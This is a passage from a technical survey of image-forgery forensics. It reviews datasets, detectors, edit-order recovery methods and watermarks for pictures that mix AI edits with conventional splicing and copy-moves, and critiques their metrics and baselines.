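loss = −ln( e^(q·p/τ) / (e^(q·p/τ) + sum of e^(q·n/τ)) )

Here p is the average of the other features from the same source, each n comes from a different source, and τ is a fixed setting. If q·p/τ is 2 and q·n/τ is 0 for each of two areas n, the loss is 0.24. If q·n/τ is also 2 for both areas, the network cannot tell the sources apart and the loss is 1.10.

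The next stage trains SAFIRE to outline the source region around a given point. Most forgery datasets have only two-valued masks, which do not show whether two edited regions share a source. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore other edited regions that may or may not share the point's source. For a point on the man, the man is labeled 1, the street next to him is labeled 0, and the patch elsewhere is ignored. To examine a new picture, SAFIRE places a grid of points on it, for example 16 × 16, outlines a region for each of the 256 points, and groups similar outlines.

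An examiner could use this to search for the photograph that the man came from. But SAFIRE doesn't show which region is the original or whether a camera or a model produced each one. It depends on the regions having different traces, so a final round of full regeneration would probably merge them into one. SAFIRE also scored poorly on single AI edits in the tests by Lek and colleagues.

### DiffSeg30k: naming the model behind each region

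*DiffSeg30k* provides the labels that SAFIRE leaves out, but only for AI edits. Its 30,000 images contain local edits made by eight diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, SDXL, FLUX.1, GLIDE, Kolors, Hunyuan-DiT and Kandinsky 2.2. Each edited pixel has a label for the model that changed it.

About half of the starting pictures are photographs from COCO, and diffusion models generated the rest from COCO captions. An automatic pipeline edited them in these steps:

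1. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL listed the objects in the picture.
2. Grounded-SAM, a program that outlines objects from their names, made a mask for each one. The pipeline dropped masks that overlapped another by an IoU of more than 0.7.
3. The pipeline chose one to three masks at random.
4. For each mask, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a prompt that changed, removed or added something. To add an object, the pipeline first removed the old one and then put the new one in the same place.
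5. A randomly chosen diffusion model carried out the edit, and its output became the input for the next round.

About 10% of the images went through one round of editing, 40% through two and 50% through three. Qwen2.5-VL then rated every result from 0 to 5 for naturalness, and the researchers discarded everything below 3, which removed about half of the images. The remaining edits are more convincing, but their selection depended on a model's ratings.

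The researchers trained three general networks for labelling pixels: FCN-8s, an older design, and the newer DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer. They trained each one twice, first to find edited pixels and then to name the model as well. FCN-8s had a mean IoU of 0.699 for finding edits and 0.203 for naming the model. The other two did much better on clean images, so the researchers also tested how they coped with compression and resizing:

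| Change to the test images | SegFormer, finding | SegFormer, naming | DeepLabv3+, finding | DeepLabv3+, naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.760 |
| Resized to 1024 pixels | 0.898 | 0.414 | 0.729 | 0.168 |
| Resized to 256 pixels | 0.360 | 0.299 | 0.751 | 0.012 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.291 | 0.188 | 0.847 | 0.014 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.260 | 0.032 | 0.782 | 0.013 |

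On clean images, the network that was better at finding edits was worse at naming the model that made them. SegFormer had most trouble recognising FLUX.1, and DeepLabv3+ had most trouble with Kolors and SDXL. Under JPEG compression, DeepLabv3+ still found most of the edited pixels but could no longer name the model at all. This suggests that diffusion models differ from one another in finer detail than an edited region differs from its surroundings. Pictures from social media have usually been both resized and compressed, so these networks could not be trusted to name the model behind an edit there. *DiffSeg30k* suggests that training on compressed and resized copies might help, but the networks in the table did not have that training.

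The networks located edits well even when they had not been trained on the models that made them. *DiffSeg30k* trained them on edits from six of its eight models and tested them on the other two, in three combinations. SegFormer's mean IoU stayed between 0.926 and 0.951, and that of DeepLabv3+ between 0.833 and 0.927. These results are far better than TruFor's in TGIF2, where retraining on one generator's edits did little for others, but *DiffSeg30k* trained on six generators at once and used clean test images. A network trained to name eight models cannot name a ninth, though it can cope with a variant of a model it knows. When *DiffSeg30k* repeated the SDXL edits with an add-on that cuts generation from 50 steps to 8, the IoU of DeepLabv3+ for the SDXL label fell only from 0.657 to 0.630.

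The labelled maps also worked well for deciding whether a picture had been edited at all. The researchers counted a picture as edited if the network marked more than 1% of it. By this rule, SegFormer had an accuracy of 0.997, compared with 0.942 for CNNSpot and 0.860 for UnivFD, two detectors that return only one score per picture. On edits by unfamiliar models, SegFormer's accuracy was at least 0.978 and UnivFD's was at most 0.768.

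DeepLabv3+ detected edits almost perfectly in AI-generated pictures (0.999) and slightly less well in photographs (0.911). The first result is hard to explain as recognition of AI content, because a diffusion model also made the background, whose correct label is "unedited". The network must have used some other difference between the edited patch and its surroundings, perhaps that the patch came from a different model or had gone through fewer rounds of processing. A network that relies on such differences might also mark a man spliced into a picture, but *DiffSeg30k* contains no conventional edits to test this.

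### Forensim: labelling the source of a copy

For conventional edits, the closest thing to a labelled map is the three-class mask from Nandi and Natarajan's Forensim model. A copy-move leaves both a source and a target in the mask, while a splice leaves only a target because its source is in another image. The labels therefore indirectly show which of the two edits took place.

Forensim finds the source by comparing every position in the picture with every other. Each position matches itself best, so the model first suppresses matches with the immediate neighbourhood:

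new similarity = similarity × d² / (d² + σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two positions. If σ is 10, the factor is 0 for a position compared with itself, 0.5 at a distance of 10 and 0.9 at a distance of 30.

Forensim then keeps matches that are strong in both directions. It calculates how likely position A is to match B among all of A's candidates, does the same from B to A, and multiplies the two numbers. For two copies of a face, both probabilities might be 0.8, for a product of 0.64. A piece of plain wall resembles hundreds of others, so its probability is split among them and the product is close to 0. Some real scenes contain strong repeats, such as identical windows, so a second module looks for signs of manipulation to tell these from copies.

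The researchers trained Forensim on splices with two-valued masks and on copy-moves with three-class masks. Some of the copy-moves came from CMFD_Anything, a new high-resolution dataset. The researchers report leading results on standard benchmarks. But on the street photograph after round 2, even a perfect Forensim mask would give the man and the sign patch the same label, because both are targets without a source in the picture. The mask would therefore not distinguish an AI edit from a splice.

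### Real and synthetic people in real and synthetic scenes

*TruEye* (Barot and Lin, 2026) labels regions by where their pixels came from. Its dataset, FineSyn, has 35,000 images, mostly of people. It includes 5,000 images for each combination of a real or synthetic person with a real or synthetic scene, plus 5,000 synthetic scenes and 10,000 authentic photographs. For most of the combinations, the researchers cut out people and placed them in scenes by hand with a web tool. FineSyn therefore includes both ordinary splices (a real person added to a different real scene) and AI-made people pasted into photographs.

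The TruEye detector divides a picture into 196 patches, sorts them into person and scene, and examines the two groups in separate streams. It labels each patch as real or synthetic. If it labels any patch on a person synthetic, it labels the whole person synthetic, and it applies the same rule to the scene. An ordinary splice has no synthetic patches, so TruEye has to use a separate signal for the whole picture to distinguish it from an authentic photograph.

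The table gives F1 for each category, next to a standard vision transformer with the same training data:

| Person | Scene | TruEye | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.947 | 0.280 |
| Real | Synthetic | 0.971 | 0.832 |
| Real | Real, but a different photograph | 0.985 | 0.815 |
| None | Synthetic | 0.964 | 0.862 |
| Authentic photograph | Authentic photograph | 0.987 | 0.776 |

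The standard network almost always failed on AI-made people in real photographs, the category that mixes AI content with hand editing, while TruEye did nearly as well on it as on the other categories. TruEye's splicing score of 0.985 is somewhat doubtful because Barot and Lin put their composites through a network that evens out light and colour. If the authentic photographs skipped that step, TruEye could have learned to recognise the colour matching instead of the splice. BG-REAL has controls to catch this kind of shortcut, but FineSyn does not.

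TruEye would also mislabel the street photograph. After round 2, the patch where the sign stood is synthetic and is part of the scene, so the correct answer under TruEye's rules would be "real person, synthetic scene". That label is wrong for most of the street and omits the fact that the man came from elsewhere.

### THEMIS: language models and scientific figures

*THEMIS* uses 4,054 questions to test whether multimodal language models can name and locate edits in the figures of scientific papers. In the part on single pictures, the model receives one panel of a figure and chooses between splicing, copy-move, AI-generated, no forgery and not sure. If it detects a forgery, it must also mark the altered blocks. Of the 624 AI cases, 550 are local edits and 74 are fully generated images.

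The benchmark's 16 language models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows five of them, with accuracy for naming the edit and IoU for locating it:

| Model | Naming: splicing | Naming: copy-move | Naming: AI | Locating: splicing | Locating: copy-move | Locating: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.435 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.167 | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.634 | 0.676 | 0.355 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.389 |
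| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.149 | 0.467 | 0.466 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.364 | 0.773 | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.552 | 0.356 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.310 | 0.584 | 0.670 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.332 |

*THEMIS* concludes that copy-move is easier to name than splicing because a model can look for repeated content as well as odd edges. The difference in scores could also come from the make-up of the test. The copy-move score is based on 242 questions, but the synthetic data contain only 92 copy-moves, so the other 150 are probably unaltered panels. In that case, a model that always answered "no forgery" would score 0.62 on copy-move, 0.34 on splicing and 0.30 on AI edits. GPT-5's 0.727 on copy-move would then be only about 0.11 higher than the constant answer, similar to its margin on splicing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would do worse than the constant answer on all three.

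The benchmark paper also concludes that locating an edit is harder than naming it for every model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.31 for naming and 0.47 for locating. Accuracy and IoU also measure different things, so a gap between them is weak evidence of which task is harder.

No panel in *THEMIS* combines two or more of splicing, copy-move and AI editing, so the benchmark has no hybrid score to compare with its single-edit scores. Its reported average of 2.08 stacked operations per sample refers to changes made to duplicated panels, such as rotating, flipping, scaling or brightening the copy. When models had to identify these changes and could select several answers, GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.38 with one operation to 0.17 with three. As in MultiEdit, a longer list of changes was harder to name in full, but all of the changes were conventional.

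The real cases do not fill the gap either. They come from 41 retracted papers and include 11 splices and 17 copy-moves. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, named half of them correctly.

### When one edit fits two labels

Suppose a forger generates a picture of a dog with an AI model, cuts the dog out in Photoshop and pastes it into a holiday photograph. The dog's pixels are AI-generated, but the forger added them by splicing. A pasted-back edit does almost the same thing automatically, so it can leave practically identical traces. A detector therefore has little chance of telling from the pixels whether a person or the software did the splicing.

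Datasets settle such cases in different ways:

- *GDD*, the set of altered satellite and aerial images, divides its edits into copy-move, splicing and full regeneration. It files pasted-back inpainting under splicing. The same diffusion model, mask and request therefore produce a "splice" or a "fully regenerated" image depending only on how the program saves the result.
- Mareen and colleagues also call their pasted-back edits "spliced", although TGIF2 contains no splices from other photographs.
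- *GIFTBench* groups edits partly by purpose. A neural network that erases a lamp counts as "removal", while a diffusion model that erases the same lamp on instruction may count as "AI-Edit".
- *MSN* (2025), a study of copy-move detection, includes copy-moves that neural networks made. For some, the researchers took a picture that someone had tampered with by hand and had a network redraw it in the style of another photograph. These are hybrids if the restyling network counts as a generative model, but their label is copy-move.

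PIXAR uses "splicing" for edits made by generative models, naming them after their visible effect. Each of these naming choices makes sense for its own dataset, and *GDD*'s also matches the traces. But a model trained on the pooled datasets gets nearly the same pixels labeled "splicing" in one place and "AI edit" in another, and no amount of training can make both answers right. Part of any measured error in naming edits may therefore come from the labels rather than the detector.

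Two separate labels per region would remove much of the conflict. One would record where the content came from, and the other what last wrote the pixels. The generated dog would be "generative model" in both, whether a person or a program pasted it. For the street photograph, the labels would look like this:

| Region | Where the content came from | What last wrote the pixels, after round 2 | What last wrote the pixels, after round 3 |
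|---|---|---|---|
| Street | The original photograph | Camera | Instruction-based editor |
| Man | Another photograph | Camera | Instruction-based editor |
| Patch where the sign stood | Inpainting model | Inpainting model | Instruction-based editor |
| Car | The original photograph, with a new colour in round 3 | Camera | Instruction-based editor |

After round 2, a detector can in principle work out both labels from the traces, since the man and the patch differ from the street and from each other. After round 3, the last column is the same for every region, so the traces give little evidence of where the man came from. A copy of the photograph he was cut from could still establish his origin.

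## Can the order of the edits be recovered?

Researchers first studied this question with simple operations on whole photographs. *Forensically Determining the Order of Signal Processing Operations* (Stamm, Chu and Liu, 2013) examined contrast enhancement and resizing. Resizing after contrast enhancement hides the trace of the contrast change, but an examiner can recover the trace by keeping only the pixels that resizing left in their original positions. *Fundamental Limits in Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (Chu, 2015) examined when the order leaves no usable evidence. Resizing and blurring both change how well neighbouring pixels predict each other, so their traces interact. When Chu enlarged a photograph 1.5 times, the two orders looked different with a strong blur but almost the same with a weaker one, and a final JPEG save hid the evidence further. In *Exploring Feature Coupling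 for Multiple Operations Type and Order Detection*, Gao, Chen and Liao identified the order of contrast enhancement and enlargement in 97% to 99.9% of test images. They also found that the order cannot be recovered for contrast enhancement and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A contrast change that keeps brighter pixels brighter does not affect which value is in the middle, so both orders give the same picture.

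### RITA: one mask after another

Splices and most AI edits change particular regions, so an examiner can also ask which region changed first. *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RITA, a localiser that draws a series of masks instead of one. It is meant to start with the most recent edit and add older ones, so each mask contains the one before it.

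RITA works in a loop:

1. The network receives the picture, an empty mask and the step number.
2. It processes the picture and the mask together at four levels of detail, then labels every pixel to produce the next mask.
3. The new mask replaces the old one, and the network runs again on the same picture.
4. The loop stops when the network gives more than 95% of the pixels an "end" label, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

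The probability of a whole series is a product of single steps:

P(all masks) = P(mask 1 | picture, empty mask) × P(mask 2 | picture, mask 1) × P(mask 3 | picture, mask 2) × …

If the three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the series has a probability of about 0.50, the product of the three. Each step depends only on the picture and the mask just before it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues justify this by noting that the current mask already includes the area of all earlier ones.

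During training, RITA receives the correct previous mask at every step. On a new picture, it has only the mask it predicted in the previous step, so an early mistake can affect later steps.

### Training on a tree of nested regions

Ordinary datasets include only the final mask, so the researchers made 3,680 training images by adding random copy-move edits to tampered pictures from CASIA v2. They arranged the edited regions of each image in a tree, with the whole picture at the root. Each new region becomes a child of the deepest region already in the tree that completely contains it.

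Suppose a forger splices the man into the street photograph, pastes a badge onto his jacket and fills the patch where the road sign stood. The badge lies inside the man, so it hangs from him. The man and the patch both hang from the whole picture. To produce a training series, a program repeatedly picks a random region with nothing left hanging from it, removes it from the tree and adds it to the mask. This tree allows three series:

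| Regions removed, in order | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge, man, patch | Badge | Man with badge | Man with badge, patch |
| Badge, patch, man | Badge | Badge, patch | Man with badge, patch |
| Patch, badge, man | Patch | Patch, badge | Man with badge, patch |

The badge always comes before the man in the series, because the forger had to paste the man before adding the badge. The patch can come at any point. Using one series per training image gives 16,161 masks, or about 4.4 per image.

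RITA can also train on ordinary datasets, which the researchers convert into two steps, with the edited region as the first mask and the whole picture as the second.

### HSIM, a test set with a mask for every step

To test RITA, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues made the Hierarchical Sequential Image Manipulation (HSIM) dataset. They used GPT-4o to plan a series of edits to each real photograph and GPT-Image-1 to carry them out. GPT-Image-1 often changed areas outside the target, so they refined the results by hand to keep the surroundings intact.

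HSIM has 2,442 editing paths, each with four or five steps and a mask for every step. A path is one acceptable order of the edits, so one picture can have several. About 79% of the pictures have between 1 and 10 paths, 19% have between 10 and 20, and the rest have more.

HSIM mainly tests AI edits. If the hand refinement only restored original pixels, the pictures contain pasted-back edits. They are hybrids only if the researchers also retouched them in other ways. The masks show where each step took place but not what kind of edit it was. RITA's synthetic training images contain copy-moves, so a low score on HSIM could mean that RITA cannot find unfamiliar AI edits, cannot order them, or both.

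### The Hierarchical Sequential Score

The researchers score a series of masks with two factors:

score = length factor × best-match F1

length factor = exp(−0.1 × (predicted steps − true steps)² / true steps)

For a four-step edit, the length factor is exp(−0.1 × 9/4) = 0.80 with one predicted mask and 0.975 with three.

To calculate the best-match F1, a program pairs each predicted mask with a true one. Each predicted mask after the first must be paired with the same true mask as the one before it or with a later one. The program chooses the pairing with the highest total F1 and divides that total by the number of predicted masks. It repeats this for every acceptable order and keeps the best result.

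The table applies these rules to a made-up picture with four nested edits and only one acceptable order. The edits' true masks cover 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pixels.

| Detector's answer | Best-match F1 | Length factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four masks in the right order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four masks in reverse order | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Only the complete final mask | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
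| The complete final mask, four times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The smallest mask, four times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary localiser that outputs one perfect mask therefore scores 0.80 without any information about order, slightly more than a detector that finds every region but reverses their order. Copying that mask four times gives a perfect score. So does copying the smallest mask, which misses three quarters of the edited area, because the calculation doesn't penalise unmatched true masks. Allowing each true mask to match only once, and counting unmatched ones as zero, would fix both problems.

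RITA was not trained on this score, so there is no reason to think it exploits these gaps. But a high score is weak evidence that a detector has recovered the order.

### RITA's results

RITA's best HSIM score was 0.469, with a best-match F1 of 0.476. The two numbers are close, so RITA usually predicted about the right number of steps, and most of the shortfall came from masks that did not match. HSIM ranged from 0.389 to 0.469 depending on the underlying network. Training on two series per image instead of one raised it from 0.455 to 0.469, but three or four series brought no further gain.

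Zhu, Zhou and colleagues report HSIM scores only for versions of RITA. A localiser that drew one mask per picture would also score 0.469 on a four-step edit if its mask had an F1 of 0.59. Without such a baseline, RITA's score does not show that it can order edits.

They also compared RITA with other localisers on ordinary test sets, where it only has to find the edited region. All the localisers in the table trained on the same mixture of conventional datasets. The AI sets are CocoGlide and AutoSplice, and the two kinds of edit are in separate images. The scores are average F1:

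| Localiser | Four conventional sets | Two AI sets | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RITA | 0.671 | 0.588 | 0.643 |
| Mesorch | 0.677 | 0.426 | 0.593 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.577 | 0.513 | 0.555 |
| CAT-Net | 0.601 | 0.399 | 0.533 |
| TruFor | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.531 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.535 | 0.414 | 0.495 |

RITA's lead over Mesorch comes entirely from the AI sets, whose edits were made by older models. The two are about equal on the conventional sets.

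The researchers credit the step-by-step design. When they changed RITA to draw its mask in one pass, its average F1 fell from 0.643 to 0.432. But that version did worse than all five other localisers, which also work in one pass, so it doesn't represent ordinary localisation well. The ordinary training data also don't record the order of edits, because their two steps are just the edited region and the whole picture. If working in steps helps, it must be for some other reason, such as letting the network revise a rough mask.

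Training on the synthetic multi-step images did not help on ordinary test sets either. RITA averaged 0.486 on seven sets after that training and 0.515 after training on ordinary CASIA v2 masks, although the two training sets also differ in size. It still beat the other localisers in the multi-step experiment, with Mesorch second at 0.435. However, MVSS-Net's published scores are the same in both experiments on every test set, and so are CAT-Net's, which is implausible if the researchers retrained the models on different data.

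RITA's results on the ordinary test images are stronger evidence against reading its steps as edits. After multi-step training, it consistently produced three steps on these images, although their labels have only one mask. The first step marked the most obvious traces, the second added related regions, and the third corrected mistakes. These steps are stages in how the network locates edited pixels, but an examiner could easily mistake them for three rounds of forgery.

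### Does nesting show which edit came first?

RITA's training data teach it how edited regions nest. This matches the order in time only in some cases.

The badge on the man's jacket is the most favourable case for recovering the order. If the forger edited only the street photograph, the badge must have come after the man. But the forger could have added the badge to the man's own photograph before splicing him into the street photograph. The masks would be the same even though the order was reversed.

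The tree accepts either order if the filled patch is far from the man, which is reasonable. It also accepts either order if the patch cuts across the man's shoulder, because neither region contains the other. In that case the picture contains evidence of the order, since the man's outline stops at the edge of the fill, but RITA's training labels don't reflect it.

In the opposite case, a later edit covers an earlier one. Suppose the forger pastes a badge onto a wall and then pastes the man in front of it. In reverse order, the man comes first, and the badge adds no new area to the mask. Under the tree's rule, the man and the badge both hang from the whole picture, so a training series may also start with the badge and then add the man. That gives the same series of masks as a badge pasted onto his jacket, although the edits happened in the opposite order.

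Whole-image edits are the extreme case. For the street photograph after round 3, a true backwards series would start with a mask of the whole picture, so the masks for the man and the sign would add nothing. HSIM avoids this problem because its makers kept each edit within its region. RITA therefore orders edits by containment, which does not reliably match the order in which they were made.

### Editing recipes for forged documents

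Another version of RITA predicts the type of operation at each step, such as erasing text, adding text or blending it in. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues trained this version on their own set of documents and ran it on forged images from another dataset, OSTF. It typically predicted erasing, then adding, then blending.

They then applied these sequences to clean documents to make 2,551 new forgeries. A neural network called LaMa erased the old text, and ordinary software drew and blurred the new text. These documents are hybrids if LaMa counts as a generative model. Adding them to the training data improved three localisers on OSTF. Mesorch's score rose from 0.175 to 0.377, while forgeries made with random operations in a random order lowered it to 0.027.

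The recovered recipes were thus useful, but the experiment did not test whether their order was correct. The random control changed both the operations and their order, so the gain could have come from choosing the right operations alone. A control with the same operations in shuffled order would separate the effect of the operations from the effect of their order.

### Modelship Attribution: the order of three face editors

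*Modelship Attribution* (Tan, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tested directly whether the order of edits to a face can be recovered. It used three programs that replace parts of a face with parts from another photograph. StyleMapGAN is a GAN that regenerates the whole image, and DiffSwap is a diffusion model. FacePartsSwap fits a 3D model of the face and blends in the new part by seamless cloning, so it is closer to splicing than to an AI edit, although the paper counts it as a generative model. Every final image went through all three programs, so these faces are arguably hybrids of AI and conventional editing.

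For each face, the researchers replaced the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows in random order. They chose a program at random for each of the four rounds, using every program at least once. This gave 16,740 sequences, which they stored as 83,700 images including the originals.

Their detector, MAT, outputs the name of the program used in each round, one at a time and in order, without having to identify which part of the face changed. It learns from pairs of images, one from an earlier stage of editing and one from a later stage, and gives more weight to the areas that differ between them.

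Two scores measure how well the order is recovered. Strict match counts a sequence only if every program is in the right place. Adaptive accuracy is the share of places that have the right program. If MAT swaps the first two programs in a four-round sequence, it scores 0 on strict match and 0.5 on adaptive accuracy.

| Version | Adaptive accuracy | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| MAT, with images from earlier stages | 0.876 | 0.760 |
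| MAT, finished image only | 0.776 | 0.645 |
| MAT, finished image only, without the extra weight on changed areas | 0.726 | 0.601 |

An examiner usually has only the finished picture, so 0.645 is the more relevant result. It is far better than random guessing, which would be right about 5% of the time because the dataset has 19 sequence labels.

MAT's advantage over other methods is less clear. The best of them, Two-Stream, treats each complete sequence as one category and scored 0.647. Its answers are either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its score is comparable to a strict match. Compared this way, Two-Stream did as well as MAT on finished images. The paper compares the other methods' scores with both of MAT's measures, which makes MAT's lead look larger on adaptive accuracy.

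The test is also narrow. Every finished picture has gone through four rounds of editing, each changing one part of the face, and MAT can choose only among three known programs. Tan and colleagues report no test on compressed images or on subjects other than faces.

### Longer histories and damaged images

Sequences are harder to recover when their length varies. In SEED, Hoi and colleagues' set of AI-edited faces, each picture has up to four changes to features such as the hair, lips or glasses, and the detector has to identify them in order. The best detectors recovered the whole sequence for 93% of pictures with one edit, 77% with two, 50% with three and 25% with four. SEED has about 200 possible sequences, which may explain part of the gap between its four-edit result and MAT's.

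Ordinary damage to the file lowers these scores sharply. The researchers' own detector, FAITH, recovered 67% of histories on average, counting unedited pictures as histories with no steps. Its score fell to 40% under the strongest JPEG compression and 12% under the strongest added noise. One fifth of the pictures in the balanced test are unedited, so a program that always answered "no edits" would have scored 20%.

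Some edit histories may be unrecoverable even from a clean file. On MultiEdit, which includes one conventional editing tool, Liu and colleagues recovered the exact order for only 1.67% of images edited in five rounds. They suspect that some of the edits give the same result in either order.

### What could reveal the order in a hybrid image?

A whole-image AI edit can show whether other edits came before or after it. In the Modelship data, a nose replaced by another program should carry StyleMapGAN's trace if the replacement came before StyleMapGAN ran, but not if it came after. Tan and colleagues did not test whether MAT uses this cue, but they found that StyleMapGAN's frequency pattern largely covers those of earlier programs.

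The same reasoning applies to a splice. A man added after a whole-image AI edit keeps the camera traces from his original photo, while one added before it loses them. The cue fails if he came from a picture that had already been through a similar model. It could show which edits came before the whole-image AI edit and which came after, but not the order within either group. No study found so far has tested it on photographs with both AI and conventional edits.

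Earlier copies of the picture offer better evidence than the finished image alone. *MAT*'s strict match was 11.5 points higher with images from earlier stages. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025) describes a network that compares two related images to determine which one came from the other. Saving an edited copy as a JPEG again adds compression artefacts to those of the original. The network isolates the artefacts in each image and uses them to infer the direction of the edit. If copies of the street photograph survive from several rounds, comparing them in pairs could put the rounds in order, and the differences between neighbouring copies would show what changed in each.

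## Do watermarks and content credentials survive mixed editing?

The detectors described so far rely on traces that cameras and editing tools leave by accident. The alternative is to mark a picture on purpose, before anyone alters it, and check the mark later. Three kinds of mark could help with hybrid images:

| Mark | Where it is | Who adds it | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
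| AI watermark | In the pixels | The AI tool | An AI tool made or processed the picture |
| Fragile watermark | In the pixels | The picture's owner | Which pixels changed after the owner marked it |
| Content Credentials | Signed data attached to the file | Cameras and editing software | The editing steps that the software recorded |

AI watermarks have to survive editing, unlike fragile watermarks, which have to break wherever someone edits the image. No study found so far has tested AI watermarks, fragile watermarks or content credentials on images known to mix AI edits with conventional editing.

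### EditGuard: a hidden picture that breaks where someone edits

An early design comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *EditGuard* (2024). One neural network hides a second picture, such as a plain blue square, inside a photograph by changing its pixels slightly. Another network recovers the hidden picture later. If someone has altered part of the photograph, the recovered picture is damaged in almost exactly the same place. The mask follows from a simple comparison:

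a pixel counts as edited if, in any colour channel, |recovered − hidden| ≥ 0.2

Pure blue is (0, 0, 1) in RGB. If the network recovers (0.05, 0.03, 0.94) at some pixel, the largest difference from pure blue in any channel is 0.06, and the pixel counts as unedited. If it recovers (0.35, 0.10, 0.70), the largest difference is 0.35, and the pixel counts as edited.

EditGuard detects a splice and an inpainted patch in the same way, because it measures damage to its watermark regardless of the cause. Its training used no forged images, but it did use noise and JPEG compression so that the watermark would survive ordinary sharing.

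EditGuard also hides a 64-bit code that identifies the owner and is meant to survive editing. If the code matches, an empty mask means the picture is intact, and a non-empty mask shows where someone has edited it. If the code does not match, either the picture never had an EditGuard watermark or someone has severely altered the whole picture.

### Blank Canvas: hiding a photograph from a segmentation model

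Song, Luo and Wan (2025), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of the SAM2 model in DeFakerOne and Detective SAM. SAM gives each pixel a score for whether it belongs to an object. The researchers search for a small change to the photograph that makes this score nearly the same everywhere, so that SAM finds nothing to outline:

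loss = average of (SAM's score − constant)² over all pixels

The method protects a photograph by making small changes to its pixels, at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, that stop the Segment Anything Model (SAM) from outlining its contents. A simple version of the search for these changes left SAM responding to edges and textures, so the full method concentrates the changes in fine detail. When someone later edits the photograph, the new pixels lack the protective change, so SAM outlines them. Anyone with a copy of SAM can run the check, without a special decoder or a hidden picture to compare against.

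The table gives F1 for both methods. The EditGuard scores come from two papers, which disagree about conventional edits:

| Test set | Kind of edit | EditGuard, in its own paper | EditGuard, in the Blank Canvas paper | Blank Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1 | Conventional | 0.954 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Columbia | Conventional | 0.988 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| NIST16 | Conventional | 0.911 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
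| Stable Diffusion inpainting | AI | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| SDXL | AI | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| RePaint | AI | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.961 |
| LaMa | AI | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.954 |

On AI edits, both methods score far higher than localisers that rely on accidental traces. MVSS-Net reached only 0.694 on the Stable Diffusion edits, even after further training on edits of this type. Both papers report identical scores for EditGuard on AI edits, so Song and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper.

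The low scores on conventional edits are hard to explain by the type of edit, since a splice should break a fragile mark as easily as an AI patch does. The two teams probably prepared these test images differently. Blank Canvas scored even lower (0.31) on Korus, another set of conventional edits. The evidence is consistent for AI edits but contradictory for conventional ones, and repeating the tests with one procedure could help resolve the conflict.

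EditGuard's high scores on conventional edits also come from an easy test. Zhang, Li and colleagues marked the authentic photographs, then pasted in unmarked altered regions from existing datasets. In a real copy-move, the forger copies pixels that are already marked. Because the hidden picture is the same blue everywhere, the copy might carry a valid mark. A man cut from another photograph with the same blue mark could also go undetected.

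Fully regenerated images are a bigger problem for EditGuard because its design assumes that the edit is pasted back into the original image, leaving the pixels outside the mask unchanged apart from noise and compression.

That holds for the street photograph after round 2. If the photographer had marked the original, the mask should cover both the spliced man and the patch where the sign stood, though it would not show which of them came from an AI model. In round 3, the editor rewrites every pixel, so probably either the mask would cover the whole picture or the owner's code would fail too. If the code failed, the examiner could not tell the photograph from an unmarked one.

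### AI watermarks after five rounds of editing

Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested eight AI watermarks on AI-generated pictures. Most of them hide a pattern in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern.

After a single edit by any of five AI editors, detectors still found seven of the eight watermarks in at least 98.6% of pictures. They found the eighth, Tree-Ring, in 63% to 80% of them.

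The researchers then ran a chain of five edits with one editor, InfEdit, each starting from the output of the one before. The edits replaced an object, changed the style, replaced the background, changed a colour or other attribute, and changed a pose or shape. The table gives the share of about 100 pictures in which the detector still found the watermark:

| Watermark | Before editing | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | 5 edits |
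|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| ZoDiac | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| HSTR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PRC, HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark and Gaussian Shading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cut-offs were meant to give false alarms on 1% of unmarked images. On fresh images, the actual rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.4% across the seven watermarks checked this way.

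The last row looks perfect, but the signal was weakening. Lee and Cho measured how far the detector's scores for marked pictures lay from those for unmarked ones:

d′ = (average marked score − average unmarked score) / √((marked variance + unmarked variance) / 2)

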